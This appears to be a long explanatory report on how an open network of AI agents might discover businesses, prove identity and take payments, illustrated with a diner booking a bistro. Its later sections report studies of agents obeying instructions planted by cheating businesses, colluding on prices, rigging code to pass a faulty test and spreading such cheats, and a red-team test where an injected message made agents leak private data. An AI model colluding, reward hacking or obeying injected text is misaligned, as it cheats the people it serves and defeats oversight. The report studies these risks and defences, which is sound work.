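| Method | Who can add an agent | Who can remove it | Who ranks the results |
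|---|---|---|---|
| Curated registry | The registry's owner | The owner | The owner |
| Crawling search engine | Anyone with a website | The website's owner, or the search engine from its own results | The search engine |
| DNS records | The domain's owner | The domain's owner, or a registrar that suspends the domain | Nobody |
| Distributed directory | Anyone with access to a participating server | The publisher | The assistant, or a service built on top |

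### How paid placement could return

An assistant would probably combine these methods, using a search service to choose the restaurant and DNS to reach it. Anyone could then publish, but the search service's operator would still decide which restaurants got the customers. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* says, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft means this as a selling point for businesses that want to run their own service, but it also applies to a public service that millions of diners use. Branscombe suggests that this control helps explain why so many companies want to write the discovery standard.

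Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely if a few discovery services become dominant, even on an otherwise open network. A service could sell places near the top of its results, as search engines do now. ARD's draft describes the score as a measure of relevance, but each service computes its own score, and the results have no standard field to mark a paid entry. The assistant's maker could also accept money from a search service for using it, or take a commission from restaurants.

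Paid placement would be harder to notice than on a search page, where a person can skip the link labelled as an advertisement. A diner whose assistant says "I've booked the Beisl for eight" never sees the list of restaurants it chose from.

There are some reasons to be less worried. An assistant can query five search services as easily as one, and Rothschild and colleagues expect intermediaries to compete fiercely because switching between them will be easy. An assistant can also contact every restaurant on a list of a hundred, so ranking tenth would matter much less than it does when a person is scrolling on a phone, though being left off the list would matter more. Paid placement can also be useful, because a good restaurant that opened last week has no reviews and may need to pay for placement to attract its first customers.

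But these protections depend on the assistant working for the diner. If its maker chooses the search service and receives a share of the advertising revenue, the maker has no reason to have the assistant look elsewhere.

### Why feedback would become scarce

Advertising is valuable today because people have time to consider only a few businesses. Assistants can consider far more, so Rothschild and colleagues expect attention to become less scarce and good human feedback to become the valuable resource. An assistant can read the menu of every restaurant in Vienna, but it can't taste the food. Descriptions are easy to write and will nearly all be flattering, so only people who have eaten at the restaurants can tell it which ones are good.

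They predict that restaurants will offer lower prices or better service to attract early customers who give useful feedback, and that new businesses will collect this feedback and use it to rank agents. Assistants might write the reviews themselves, based on how satisfied their users were.

That last possibility weakens the prediction a little. Few people now bother to record how their dinner was, but an assistant can ask after every booking, so feedback could become plentiful, though credible feedback from strangers would remain scarce.

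An open network could also become closed this way. The search service with the most trustworthy feedback gives the best recommendations, which bring it more diners and so more feedback. The Beisl can move its catalog to another domain in an afternoon, but it can take its ten years of reviews only if the search service allows it.

### False claims and fake reviews

ARD lets publishers write their own sample queries, which search services use for ranking. A restaurant in Graz, two and a half hours from Vienna by train, could add "book a table in Vienna tonight" and appear in the results. A spammer could publish thousands of such entries. An entry that claims to come from a domain is supposed to carry proof of identity from that domain, which guards against impersonation. But a fraudster could still register `best-vienna-tables.example` and prove that he owns it.

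The proof can be weak. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that checking a signature is circular if anyone who can change the catalog can also change the key used to verify the signature. ARD entries can also link to audits and certificates, but in the specification's examples the company hosts its audit reports on its own website.

A domain's owner can exaggerate in a signed DNS record, just as on a signed Agent Card. DNS holds no reviews, so no one can fake them there, but the assistant has to get reviews from somewhere else.

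In AGNTCY's directory, a fraudster could publish ten thousand records under the restaurant skill. Every record would pass the integrity check, and the assistant would have to sort through them without a default ranking. The design lets others attach signed evaluations to a record, which helps if the assistant knows the signers, but one person can create a thousand signers. NANDA's signed statements help only as far as the assistant trusts their issuers, and it would have much better reason to trust a city's food inspectors than a company that sells certificates.

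A curated registry resists false claims best, because its staff can check them in person, for example by eating at the Beisl. An agent could still behave well until it was approved and then change. Because the registry's owner can remove entries, competitors would also be tempted to send in fake complaints to have the Beisl expelled.

Fake reviews threaten any design that ranks by reputation. Language models can produce convincing reviews in any quantity, so a search service would need evidence that each reviewer was a customer. If it required proof of a paid booking, each fake review would cost at least a deposit. But a restaurant owner could book his own tables and pay the deposits to himself.

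### The case for central filtering

A company that handled both bookings and payments would have a better chance of catching him. It could see that forty glowing reviews were linked to three payment cards, or that diners often asked for refunds. On an open network, these clues are scattered among many assistants, banks and restaurants, and privacy rules may prevent them from pooling the data.

Checking is also expensive, so it makes sense to share the cost. If one registry sends an inspector to the Beisl, every diner benefits, whereas a thousand separate assistants would either repeat the work or, more likely, skip it. Diners might reasonably pay a few per cent more for dinner if the checks keep them from booking restaurants that don't exist.

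Microsoft's account of ARD argues against this by citing the Web's history, in which search engines replaced hand-made directories that couldn't keep up. But search engines are also central filters. They remove spam and rank what remains, and the Web would be close to unusable without them. A web of agents will need filters of some kind, and the harder problem is making sure that diners and restaurants can leave a bad one.

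A filter can make mistakes even when its operator means well. In September, APIs.io discovered that 52 of its 226 grades were wrong, and that 46 of those, a fifth of all its grades, made a provider's card look worse than it was. It had published its rules and evidence, and it corrected the grades. The errors did little harm because few customers choose a business by its APIs.io grade. If a search service that supplied most of Vienna's diners made the same mistake, a restaurant could lose most of its customers, and the owner might never learn why.

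ARD reduces this danger by keeping the catalog on the restaurant's own domain, where competing services can all index it. However, its draft defines no way for a restaurant to take its reviews to another service. AGNTCY's signed evaluations come closer to making reputation portable, since anyone can copy and check them, but somebody would still have to work out which signers are real diners.

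## How would a service know whose agent it is dealing with?

A restaurant that receives a booking from an agent can't tell from the message alone who is behind it. This problem, often called agent identity, combines four questions: which software sent the message, which company or person runs that software, which diner it is acting for, and what that diner has allowed it to do.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A famous company's assistant may be acting for someone who asked it only to compare menus, and a diner who wants a table may be using a program nobody has heard of. The bistro doesn't always need all four answers, and it can tell any caller whether the soup contains flour without knowing any of them. It needs to recognise whoever runs a bot to stop that bot from taking every table on Valentine's Day, and it needs a person who agreed to the charge before it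 can bill for a no-show.

### A signed request, field by field

Websites recognise bots mainly by the name in each request, the network address it comes from, or a secret key arranged beforehand. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains the weaknesses of these methods: anyone can copy a name, cloud addresses have several layers of owners and tenants, and no assistant can arrange a separate secret with every website. The draft, from the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, would have the agent's provider sign each request with a private key and publish the matching public key so that websites can check the signature.

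The assistant's first message to the bistro would then carry three extra headers. (The fingerprint and signature are much longer in practice, and the second header would be a single line.)

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: bistro.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796644800;
                 expires=1796645100;
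                 keyid="ba3e64==";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k9QxT2==:
```

- `Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the provider publishes its public keys, at a well-known address.
- The brackets after `Signature-Input` list what the signature covers. `@authority` is the host that the request is for, `bistro.example`, so nobody can reuse the signature at another restaurant. The second item is the `Signature-Agent` address itself.
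- `created` and `expires` are times in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature lasts five minutes, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours.
- `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, which the bistro's server needs if the provider has published several.
- `tag` marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems sign requests in the same format.
- `Signature` is the result of signing all of this with the private key.

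The bistro's server fetches the keys from `assistant.example`, finds the one with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.

If the check succeeds, the bistro knows that someone with a key published at `assistant.example` signed the request. It can recognise the same caller next week, which is the draft's main purpose. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another.

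The signature in this example doesn't cover the booking either. Someone who obtained the headers could attach them to a request for twelve people, and the signature would still be valid until the five minutes ran out. The assistant can prevent this by also signing the path and a digest of the message, but the draft doesn't require that, because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Leaving it optional is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but an agent that commits its user to a £20 deposit needs the extra protection.

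The draft gives a service some help in identifying who runs an agent but hardly any in identifying the software, since a company can use the same key for ten different programs. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets operators publish their identity, their purpose and how many requests to expect, but this information would be self-reported. Proving which program is running requires remote attestation, in which a chip signs a fingerprint of the software. A restaurant probably has little need for that, because it cares much more about whether the diner turns up than about which model the assistant uses.

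According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide for site owners on natielimelech-en.pages.dev, OpenAI already signs Operator's requests, Google is experimenting with signing, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel check signatures. The standard is late: the guide gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for sending it for final review, but the first official draft from the group writing it dates from September.

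Some of the delay reflects disagreement about its purpose. At a meeting in November 2025, three experienced participants asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). Another participant pointed out that anyone can post someone else's public key at their own address and so confuse the two parties. The September draft deals with at least part of this problem by making servers look up the address and the key together.

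### Identifiers that need no registration

The decentralised identifiers (DIDs) in the Agent Network Protocol also lead to a published key. The protocol defines its own kind, with identifiers such as `did:wba:assistant.example`, which still depend on a domain name. Other kinds keep the key on a blockchain or derive the identifier from the key, so no domain registrar can take the identifier away. But there are more than 200 kinds, and the bistro's software would support only a few.

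A DID proves only that its holder controls a key. To learn that the key belongs to a real company, the bistro needs a signed statement from a source it already trusts, such as a company register.

*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an IETF draft, gives every agent its own key and an identifier tied to a domain. According to the draft, developers of ordinary software know in advance which services it will call and can register with each one, but an assistant may encounter a service for the first time while it is running. Others want identity built into MCP. A W3C community group saw a demonstration of one such scheme in April, according to the minutes, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

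### Tokens and delegation records

None of this identifies the diner, so most proposals use OAuth to do that. When the diner signs in, the assistant receives a token that lists its permissions, called scopes (for example, `bookings:read` and `bookings:write`), and usually has an expiry date. The assistant never needs the diner's password, and the diner can cancel the token without changing the password.

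OAuth usually requires an assistant to register with a service in advance. The assistant can avoid this by giving a web address where it publishes its details, so the service can read them at first contact. IETF's *oauth* (2026) lists a draft of this idea among the topics for the OAuth group's July meeting.

Scopes are rather blunt. With `bookings:write`, the assistant can book a table for two with a £20 deposit, but it can also book for forty with a £400 deposit. A signed delegation record could be more exact. Here is a simplified one in an invented format:

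```
{ "from":   "the diner's public key",
  "to":     "the assistant's public key",
  "action": "book one table at bistro.example",
  "limits": { "guests": 2, "deposit": "20 GBP for the whole table" },
  "expires": "2026-12-08T00:00:00Z",
  "signature": "made with the diner's private key" }
```

The diner's phone signs the record, and the assistant presents the record along with the request. If the assistant hands the job to a second agent, it can attach another record with the same or tighter limits, and the bistro can check the whole chain of records.

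The records also differ in how useful they are as evidence in a dispute. With OAuth, the evidence that the diner agreed sits mostly on the bistro's server, so an outsider has to take the bistro's word. Anyone with a copy of the signed delegation record, including the diner's bank, can check it. But the diner has to look after a private key, and withdrawing permission is harder. The bistro can cancel an OAuth token at once, while a signed record stays valid until it expires unless the bistro checks a list of withdrawn records. The signature also proves only that the diner's key approved the limits, and the diner may have tapped "agree" without reading them.

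### A booking under the Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, combines several of these pieces. Meta, which makes the assistant Muse, and Sierra, which builds service agents for businesses, lead the project. They announced it on 6 October 2026, published a draft three days later and released version 1.0 on 13 November, according to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page about its co-founder. Its backers say it replaces the all-or-nothing choice companies face today, which is to either block an assistant or let it sign in as the user and do anything the user can.

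A restaurant takes part by publishing a file at `https://bistro.example/.well-known/poppy.json`. The bistro's might include the following, based on the version 1.0 sample in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026):

```
{ "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": { "name": "Bistro", "domain": "bistro.example" },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "bookings:read":  "See your bookings",
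      "bookings:write": "Make, change and cancel bookings" },
    "scope_hints": {
      "bookings:read":
        { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
      "bookings:write":
        { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true } } } }
```

The bistro chooses the scopes and describes each one in words a diner can understand. The assistant learns from the hints that one scope allows changes it can't undo.

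The next steps follow the example in Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, which uses the first draft:

1. The assistant looks up the bistro's sign-in service and checks that the service lists `bistro.example` as one of its domains. Otherwise a fraudster's file could send diners to a sign-in service that has nothing to do with the restaurant.
2. It opens a session as a guest. It can ask about free tables and allergens without identifying the diner, if the bistro allows that.
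3. When it needs to book, it sends the diner to the bistro's own sign-in page. The diner signs in there and chooses whether to grant read access, write access or both.
4. The assistant receives its tokens and makes the booking through the bistro's API, its website or its service agent. One session covers all three, so the bistro can connect the question about flour with the booking that followed.
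5. The access lasts until the diner or the bistro revokes it.

A company may also let the assistant sign in with the diner's email and password, which is convenient but removes much of the protection in the third step.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an outside developer's software kit for the first draft that adds several safeguards. The kit gives each company a different ID for the same user, so two restaurants can't compare their lists to find shared customers. It ties each token to a key that the assistant holds, so a stolen token is useless by itself. For important actions, the company proposes an exact operation and the user approves that version. If the bistro then raised the deposit, the assistant would need a new approval.

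Version 1.0 doesn't yet offer signed approvals or payments tied to them, though PyTorchKR lists both as future work. Poppy can show the bistro that a diner let an assistant make bookings, but it doesn't give the diner a signed record of having approved £20 for the table.

### Who uses it

On paper, Poppy has spread quickly. Every Shopify shop publishes a Poppy file automatically, Muse looks for one on each site it visits, and more than 100 companies have signed up as design partners. OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare joined in October. According to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the named partners at that point.

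Use is harder to judge, because nobody has published figures for completed tasks, and a file that Shopify adds by default is weak evidence that the shop's owner wants agents as customers. On 17 November PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and Mercury, a financial company that Sierra lists as live. All four still published version 0.4 files, which an assistant built only for 1.0 can't read. The protocol had gone through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026). At Turkish Airlines, an assistant can look up fares and bookings but can't yet complete a purchase within the conversation. The third launch partner, the lender Synchrony, is only exploring what it might do.

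On the day Poppy was announced, the companies Decagon and Instinct launched PACT, a competitor that addresses the same problem of consent, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). Both companies are also involved in Poppy, so PACT and Poppy may well merge.

### Proof that the diner meant to pay

A permission to book doesn't show that the diner agreed to a particular charge. Card payment systems assume that a person makes the purchase. When an agent makes it instead, it is unclear who is liable, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from that problem. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work*, no single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the whole Web. Three protocols handle the payment step quite differently.

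The first version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, relies on signed records called mandates. If the diner is present, the bistro and the diner's device both sign the final terms and price. If the diner is away, the device signs limits in advance, and the assistant may buy anything within them. Another record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, requires the diner to press a button in the chat but doesn't require a signature. The payment company then issues a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum sum, until a set time. The assistant passes the token to the seller without revealing the card number.

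x402 is a payment protocol begun by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. When the assistant sends a request, the bistro's server replies with a price and HTTP's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The assistant signs a transfer of digital currency and repeats the request with the transfer attached. The signing key may belong to the assistant, in which case the signature proves nothing about what the diner wanted.

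| Protocol | What carries the authority | Who signs or issues it | Who bears a disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The final terms, or limits set in advance | Seller and buyer sign the terms; the buyer signs the limits | The payment network's rules decide, with the mandates as evidence |
| ACP | A token with a seller, a maximum and an expiry | The payment company issues it | Usually the seller at first, as with other online card payments |
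| x402 | A transfer of a fixed sum to a fixed address | Whoever holds the wallet's key | The buyer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

Suppose the bistro thinks the deposit is £20 a head and tries to take £40. Under ACP the charge fails if the token's maximum is £20. Under x402 the bistro can't take more than the signed transfer. Under AP2 the bank may find that the charge doesn't match the mandate, and if the money has already gone, the diner has signed evidence to support a refund claim.

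Now suppose the bistro takes the correct £20 but keeps it after a timely cancellation. The limits no longer help, because the sum was right. An ACP buyer can dispute the card payment, and so can an AP2 buyer, with better evidence if the signed terms included the refund deadline. An x402 payment is final, so the buyer can only ask the bistro for a refund. This is a poor fit for a restaurant deposit, though it suits a program buying a tenth of a penny's worth of data, where a dispute would cost far more than the purchase.

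AP2 has the strongest evidence of the three, but it also asks the most of diners, sellers and banks. ACP asks much less and still struggled to attract sellers. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature for which it had built ACP, in late March 2026 after only about twelve merchants had joined, according to Godberry Studios (2026), a small software business. It is unclear how much the protocol had to do with that. PayPal's *Making Sense of the AI Shopping Protocol Moment* (2026) describes ACP as designed mainly for connecting merchants to ChatGPT, which would have limited its appeal elsewhere. (PayPal sells payment services to the same merchants.)

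### Records that both sides can check

If a dispute arises a month later, the assistant's maker and the bistro will each have a log, and each can edit its own. In November 2026 the IETF held a session in San Francisco, called AUDIT, on whether to start work on this problem. The agenda separated logging from auditing. Roughly, a log is a record one party keeps for itself, and an audit needs a record that somebody else can check. The speakers covered three uses: an ordinary person's agent, agents that set up a company's cloud computers, and records of what an agent heard and read. The organisers ruled out presentations of solutions and gave the longest slot, half an hour, to open discussion of what a working group should do. Any resulting standard is probably years away.

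The techniques already exist. The bistro could sign its refund terms when it makes the offer, and the assistant could sign its acceptance. Either side could then send a hash of the exchange to an independent log, which returns a dated receipt. The log never receives the booking, but if the bistro later produced an altered version, the hash of that version wouldn't match the logged one. SCITT, an IETF effort that the agenda listed as related work, uses such receipts for records about software and other supply chains.

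Such a record can't show that either side told the truth, or rule out that something important happened outside it, such as a phone call from the manager. It also wouldn't show why the assistant accepted the offer. For that, somebody would have to keep the diner's original instructions and whatever the assistant had read, which may include a diary, details of a medical condition and other people's emails.

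### What accountability costs

Records that are useful for settling disputes also show where people eat, with whom and at what price. Signed requests reveal more about some people than others. If ten million people use an assistant whose maker signs with one key, the bistro learns very little about any of them from the signature. Someone who runs an assistant at home, under her own domain name, would in effect sign every request with her name, so the people who have taken the most care to avoid the large companies would be the easiest to track.

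*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit the rate of requests, without tying a request to a particular sender. Rescorla was one of the three people who had asked the Web Bot Auth group to define its problem first. The group's July agenda set aside 40 minutes each for his draft and the signing draft (IETF, 2026).

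Anonymous requests would work well for menus and opening hours, and would stop a bot from asking a million times a day, but they can't support a no-show fee. Services could sensibly ask for more identification as the stakes rise, much as Poppy's guest sessions allow. The risk is that businesses will ask everyone to sign in from the start, because knowing who is asking about prices is commercially useful.

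The other danger is that a few firms will decide which agents count as verified. Web Bot Auth doesn't require this, since anyone with a web address can publish a key and each site can decide whom to trust. But a bistro won't research thousands of unfamiliar domains. It will probably accept the default list of the company that hosts or protects its website. Cloudflare, one such company, checks signatures for its customers. A Cloudflare employee helped write both the signing draft and the proposal for operators' cards. The company also worked with Visa on a scheme, built on Web Bot Auth, for identifying shopping agents, and it is a design partner of Poppy.

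The browser wars are a discouraging precedent. New browsers got past servers' lists by claiming to be well-known ones, and a signature makes that trick impossible. This protects diners from impostors, and it also removes the newcomer's way in. (Whether a site may turn away an agent that has identified itself honestly is the subject of a later section.)

Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that most customers will accept whatever access the sign-in page recommends, so whoever sets the default in effect sets the standard. He advises businesses to ask who sets those terms, whether an uncertified agent could still reach their business, and what being reachable will cost. He also finds less in Poppy's announcement about what happens when an agent's interests differ from its customer's.

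A walled garden handles most of these problems well. Its owner keeps the log and refunds the £20, and it can also hide the diner's name from the bistro because it already knows both of them and the assistant. The diner gives up some privacy to the owner but has only one company to complain to. Many people already accept this trade-off when they pay by card.

An open network could manage with less identification if it relied more on deposits. A bistro that has already received £20 for a table doesn't need to know much about who is booking, so a diner with an obscure home-made assistant could book as easily as anyone else. But a tout who can resell a Saturday table for £100 will also pay the £20, so the bistro would still want to know whether the same person had just booked its other nine tables.

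## What happens when agents that do not know each other deal freely?

A restaurant can check who is calling and take a deposit, but either it or the diner can still get a bad deal. Few open networks of agents exist to study, so most of the evidence on how agents treat strangers comes from simulations. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a whole market of agents. Several of them had also written *The Agentic Economy*, so they were testing their own idea.

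### A simulated market

The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some experiments and contractors in others. A typical customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searched a directory, messaged restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one.

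A customer gained only if the order met every requirement. Bansal and colleagues valued such a meal at twice its average price, and her gain was that value minus what she paid. If the flautas cost $11 on average and she paid $10 at a suitable restaurant, she gained $12. If the restaurant had no outdoor seating, she lost $10.

With an ordinary keyword search, assistants running the leading commercial models of 2025 did better than either picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes or picking the cheapest of those without checking the amenities. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The agents could therefore question each other well enough, and much of the loss came from the search returning the wrong restaurants.

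Longer lists left customers worse off. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw, which weakens the hope that assistants will make ranking matter less by questioning every restaurant on a long list.

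### The first offer

Every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

The same assistants were much fairer to businesses in a list. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. It seems they could compare options that arrived together but didn't wait for options that arrived separately. If so, a simple remedy may be to have ordinary code hold all the offers for two minutes and then show them to the model at once.

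Newer evidence also suggests that list order can affect agents' choices. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small open models nearly always took the hotel listed first, while the other 23 weighed price and quality, but in very different ways. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, so a traveller's choice of assistant could cost her a lot of money even if every hotel was honest.

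Nobody seems to have repeated the first-offer test with 2026 models. The nearest follow-up is Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), where a buyer's agent haggles over one product for up to ten rounds. The seller always opens above the buyer's secret maximum. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models closed nearly every deal, but got the buyer almost none of the possible saving. If a caterer would accept £10 a head and the customer would pay up to £20, these agents would tend to settle near £20. Telling GPT-5.4 to bargain hard for its user raised its score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

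A diner booking a table at a posted price would lose nothing this way. The weakness matters for custom deals, such as catering for forty people, which are supposed to be the main advantage of agents that can talk freely.

### Fake awards and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards, making up reviews, spreading false alarms about rivals, or planting instructions telling assistants to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

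The market resembled an open network in that any assistant could deal with any business. But one central server ran the search, messages and payments, and the businesses were invented. No customer returned to a restaurant, so a dishonest one had no reputation to lose and the customers it cheated had no chance to learn. The results therefore apply better to a marketplace that admits everybody than to a web of agents, where several search services and payment systems would compete.

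### One agent each, or one for everyone

When several people share something, such as a dinner order, one agent can act for all of them or each person can send her own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five models. Separate agents could message each other, but they usually did worse. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

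| What the users shared | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent each | One agent each, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for all, with 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
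| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, the closest to a restaurant, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people placed a shared food order or booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was available to that agent in time in only 47–67% of cases.

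Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the agents tried again without it.

These remedies added rules or roles, and none required one company to own all the agents. In the clinic, three extra instructions were enough. In the computing budget, an added agent led the team and ranked jobs by value, although this didn't close the gap in the largest teams. An open protocol could include a rule about unread messages, or a bistro's server could wait to confirm a group booking until every guest's agent had agreed. Getting agents that don't know each other to accept a leader is harder than adding rules like these.

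The agents represented different people with different aims, as they would on an open network, but none was set up to lie, and they worked on a shared platform that could enforce rules. The single agent also had a large advantage because it saw everyone's requests, but diners might not want to tell a stranger's agent about their medication.

### Agents that agree too easily

Rival businesses' agents may cooperate when customers need them to compete. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight Claude agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

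Agents for rival bistros would see each other's prices on almost any network, open or closed. A marketplace owner sees every sale, so it would be well placed to notice a pattern in those prices. It is less clear whether the owner would act if it earns a percentage of each sale.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass it and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Among agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated after seeing in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

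Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Those two figures come from one model working on one problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The spread is real, but it depends heavily on the model and the task.

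Catching cheats did not always deter other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Warnings worked better. When the honest agents in the large networks posted them, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

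A diner's assistant normally sees only its own conversation with the bistro, so it has no other assistants to copy. That would change if assistants shared tips. One might report that the bistro forbids booking three tables and cancelling two, but that its software never checks whether anyone does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board. Those agents shared a goal, however, and strangers would have less reason to help each other.

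### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, is the best-known place for strangers' agents to share tips. Agents can post, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents and described the discussions as free of human users.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) is more sceptical and tries to separate the agents' own activity from people's. The software that runs these agents wakes them at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests that an agent is acting on its own schedule, and irregular posting that a person is prompting it. The test takes the gaps between an account's posts and divides their standard deviation by their average. A result below 0.5 counts as autonomous activity, and one above 1.0 as human intervention. An agent that posted every half hour, give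 or take a few minutes, would score well below 0.5.

This is a sensible test of what triggered a post, but not of whose idea the post was. A person could write an agent's instructions in the morning and leave it to post on schedule all day, so any estimate of the human share is rough.

*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which found an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys. An API key works like a password for a program, so people who had one might also have been able to post as somebody else's agent. Reuters was reporting the exposure by 2 February, days after the forum opened, according to the references in *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Meta bought Moltbook in March.

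Research on Moltbook mostly measured posts, replies and votes. One analysis, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the activity may be a thin imitation of human forums, without sustained exchange. It also allows that agents' social life might look different from ours.

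Although Moltbook brought strangers' agents together, it offers little evidence about how they would book a table or honour a refund. It is more useful as a security case, because it admitted almost any agent but kept their keys in one place, and one mistake exposed all the keys.

### Why prompt injection is harder to contain between strangers

Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

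An assistant can't ignore every instruction from a stranger, because dealing with a business involves following some of them. The bistro's agent may reasonably ask for the number of guests, a phone number and a deposit by Friday. The assistant has to meet these requests but refuse one for the diner's whole address book. It also has access to things an attacker would want, such as a diary, medical details and permission to spend money.

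When one company owns all the agents, its engineers can choose the models, limit what each agent may do, trace a bad message and switch everything off. Nobody has that power over both a diner's assistant and a bistro's agent. A2A is designed to hide each agent's workings from the other, so the assistant can't tell what the bistro's agent has been reading. Even if the bistro is honest and its agent has a valid signature, the agent could pass on text that another customer planted in a message. The signature wouldn't make that text safe to read, though it would help investigators afterwards.

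Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests of such attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. In one test, a message persuaded an agent to reveal private data and pass the request on. The request reached all six agents in the test and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. In another test, three accounts that the attacker controlled vouched for each other, and many agents accepted this as independent confirmation.

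Some agents became more careful over time. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. These are case studies, so they show that such attacks can succeed, but not how often.

Microsoft contrasts this network, where even GPT-5 struggled, with the simulated market, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. This suggests that networks are harder to defend, but the models and attacks also differed, so the network may not be the only reason.

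*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because self-spreading messages exploit the same instruction-following that makes agents useful. That is good reason not to expect a complete fix, but developers can still limit the damage. Ordinary code could cap the deposit at £20 and require the diner's approval for anything else. The part of the assistant that reads strangers' messages could work without access to the diary. A restaurant's answer could also go into fixed fields, so that the time field accepts only a time.

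Each of these limits restricts the free conversation that distinguishes a web of agents from an ordinary API. That loss seems small when booking a table for two, but larger when arranging a catering job.

### The safety case for a wall

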